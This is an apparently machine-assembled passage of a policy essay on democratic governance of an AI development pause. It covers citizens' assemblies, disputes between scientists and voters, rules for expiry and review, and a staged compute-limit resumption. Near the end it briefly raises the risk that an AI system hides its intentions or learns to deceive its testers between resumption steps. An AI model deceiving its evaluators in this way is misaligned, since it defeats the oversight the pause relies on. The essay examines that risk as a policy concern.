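The OECD had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies and similar bodies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*. Ireland's are the best known, and Landemore has written elsewhere that they led to referendums. In 2017 one recommended legalising abortion, and the next year 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. A later assembly recommended changing what the constitution says about families and care. The government put its own versions to a vote in March 2024, and 68 and 74 per cent of voters rejected them. So an assembly's approval is useful evidence of public buy-in but can't replace it.

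In France's climate convention, 150 people chosen by lottery made 149 proposals for cutting emissions. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which advocates governing by lottery, claims that the government has implemented more than 60 per cent of them. But in early 2021 the convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

The 2021 Global Assembly presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but it had no visible effect on what governments agreed. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) describe a permanent successor, planned to start with climate, and acknowledge that such bodies have had weak links to power.

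Technology companies have tried smaller versions. Landemore reports that Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality. She advised an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to invent ways of consulting the public, and says it never led to anything on the scale the company could support. Anthropic's 2023 experiment with about 1,000 Americans produced a model that was less biased in some respects.

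These cases show that randomly chosen people can master difficult material and reach sensible conclusions, but none of the groups had power over an industry that governments and investors were determined to expand. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers have paid too much attention to short-lived assemblies and should study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. This matters for a long pause because an assembly that has disbanded can't defend its decision when a company challenges it.

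Holding an assembly too early could also do harm. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that decided air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Years later, people might have said the public had already settled the question. An assembly on ending a pause should therefore meet when there is a specific system to consider, and its approval shouldn't extend to later systems.

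### When scientists and the public disagree

The first possibility is that scientists are satisfied but the public refuses. Something similar has happened with genetically modified crops in Europe. Most scientists consider the approved varieties as safe to eat as ordinary food, but since 2015 European Union law has allowed member states to ban growing them for other reasons, and more than half have done so.

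In that situation, the risk of extinction no longer justifies the pause. The legislature may still refuse to lift it, but it should say openly that safety isn't the reason and vote again at fixed intervals. Barnett gives a figure of 68 million deaths a year. If AI would have prevented a tenth of them, each year of refusal would mean 6.8 million more deaths.

The opposite case, in which the public approves but scientists put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, is harder. That risk would mean 820 million expected deaths among 8.2 billion people. By comparison, British safety regulators treat a one in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that an industrial site may impose on a member of the public.

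Voters might approve resuming development because they don't believe the risk estimate, or because they believe it and think the benefits are worth the risk. In the first case they haven't made an informed decision, and someone should put the evidence to them again. The second is a disagreement about values, on which scientists have no special authority. The best approach is to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, separately from estimating how large the risk is. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests that an assembly could set the bounds within which officials may act in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. If this were applied to a pause, citizens would choose the highest acceptable risk before they knew which company stood to gain, and scientists would report when a project's risk fell below that limit.

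*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for a different purpose. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would study AI for three months and then select three sets of principles for AI models. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of these sets. A government technical centre would test the models and warn of new risks but would have no vote.

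If citizens knowingly set the limit at 10 per cent, the only reasons left to pause would be the risk of extinction and the complaint of foreigners who had no vote. The pause should then continue as long as safety research is still reducing the risk at a useful rate. If research has stalled, Bostrom's results suggest that people who count only present lives might rationally go ahead.

In the last case, scientists and voters are both satisfied, but one firm would control the superintelligence. The institute's two conditions for ending the prohibition would be met. The concern about concentrated power would still be a reason to pause, but only for that firm, and its competitors could continue. The firm could resume once independent bodies held joint control of the computers. Before then, someone should test the arrangement, for example with a drill in which a person playing an executive orders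 the system to do something unlawful and the independent bodies try to stop it. Whoever certifies the arrangement should answer to courts and to legislators from more than one party, because the government of the day might want the same control for itself.

### Pauses that don't end

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a temporary pause could easily become indefinite. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years under restrictions with no fixed end. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law, keep extending a short one, or regulate so strictly that nobody could comply. He gave American nuclear power as an example of the last, since building reactors is legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

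His example of repeated extension is Germany, which announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later abandoned nuclear power altogether. The example is weaker than it looks, because Germany had already decided in 2002 to phase out its reactors and had only postponed their closure in 2010. Parliament then voted for the final phase-out by a large majority, so the German public chose the policy through its representatives.

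Barnett's best argument is that a pause might be hard to end. If the main fear is that an AI system will hide its intentions, and the law requires proof that it isn't doing so before development resumes, developers might not be able to supply that proof for decades. He also expected legislators to hesitate because capabilities might jump when the pause ended, and he expected people with other motives, such as protecting jobs, to campaign for an extension. Meanwhile, each extra year would add less to safety than the one before.

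Pauses can also end too soon. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests had no inspectors and no agreed procedure for ending it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Barnett still counts the moratorium among those that became permanent, because a treaty banned most kinds of test in 1963.

Opponents of a pause argued in November 2026 that it would end investment in AI and that nobody would then reverse it. Investors who expect better models fund developers' data centres. If the law forbade those models, lenders might withdraw and engineers might find other work. Industries can lose their skills this way. Americans built hardly any reactors for decades, and the two new ones at Vogtle in Georgia then opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

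The argument is plausible for a halt of many years with no end date. It's much less plausible for a short one, because companies could keep selling their existing models, and Anthropic's shares didn't suffer from its six-week delay. If superintelligence is worth as much as its supporters believe, investors should also return once the law allows. The argument also conflicts with the fear of a sudden jump in capabilities after a pause, because if investment collapsed, companies would buy far fewer chips and have less unused computing power when training resumed.

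### Expiry dates, reviews and resumption in stages

The simplest way to keep a pause from lasting indefinitely is to set an expiry date, after which it ends unless legislators vote to renew it. This makes them look at the evidence again, though they may keep renewing the pause. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in 2001 and kept renewing them until some lapsed in 2020. An expiry date also carries a risk when the pause is meant to prevent extinction, because a deadlocked legislature could allow dangerous work to restart by failing to vote.

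The rule for what happens when nobody decides therefore matters as much as the date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that would make a federal centre evaluate models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. An understaffed centre would let models through by being slow. If a missed deadline instead kept a pause in place, an agency could prolong the pause forever by never finishing its review. A better rule would pass an overdue review to a second body with a short deadline of its own.

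| Reason | What should end the pause | Who could certify it | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nearly all of an expert panel put the project's risk below a limit agreed beforehand | Independent scientists with access to the system | The pause continues, and a second panel takes over |
| Legitimacy | An accountable body votes, knowing the scientists' estimate | A legislature, perhaps after a citizens' assembly | The pause lapses |
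| Power | Independent bodies share control and have tested it | Inspectors who answer to courts and the legislature | The pause continues for any developer that refuses shared control |

If the pause lapses when Congress holds no vote, companies have a reason to lobby against holding one. Congress could prevent that by guaranteeing a vote in the law that creates the pause, as it has done for trade agreements.

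Regular reviews would show whether the pause was achieving anything. Every six months, say, officials could publish the panel's latest estimate of the risk, what researchers had learned, and which medical or other benefits the pause had delayed. If two reviews in a row found no progress, legislators would have to change the research programme or explain why waiting longer would help.

Work could also resume in stages. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang thinks translation and other uses known to be safe should speed up, while computing power meant for unknown territory should go to safer areas. Tang also calls any irreversible damage very bad, whether or not it leads to extinction.

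For frontier models, the law could triple the limit on training compute each time the panel was satisfied with the previous step. Three steps, with six months of testing for each, would raise the limit from 5 × 10²⁶ operations to about 1.4 × 10²⁸ in a year and a half. Researchers would get the more capable systems that Ball thinks they need, investors would see how development could continue, and developers couldn't use all their accumulated chips at once. If a model failed its tests, the limit could be lowered again.

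Staged resumption works best if danger grows gradually. But a system might become able to deceive its testers between two steps, and they might then approve the next one because everything looked normal. Smaller steps reduce that risk but make the pause longer.
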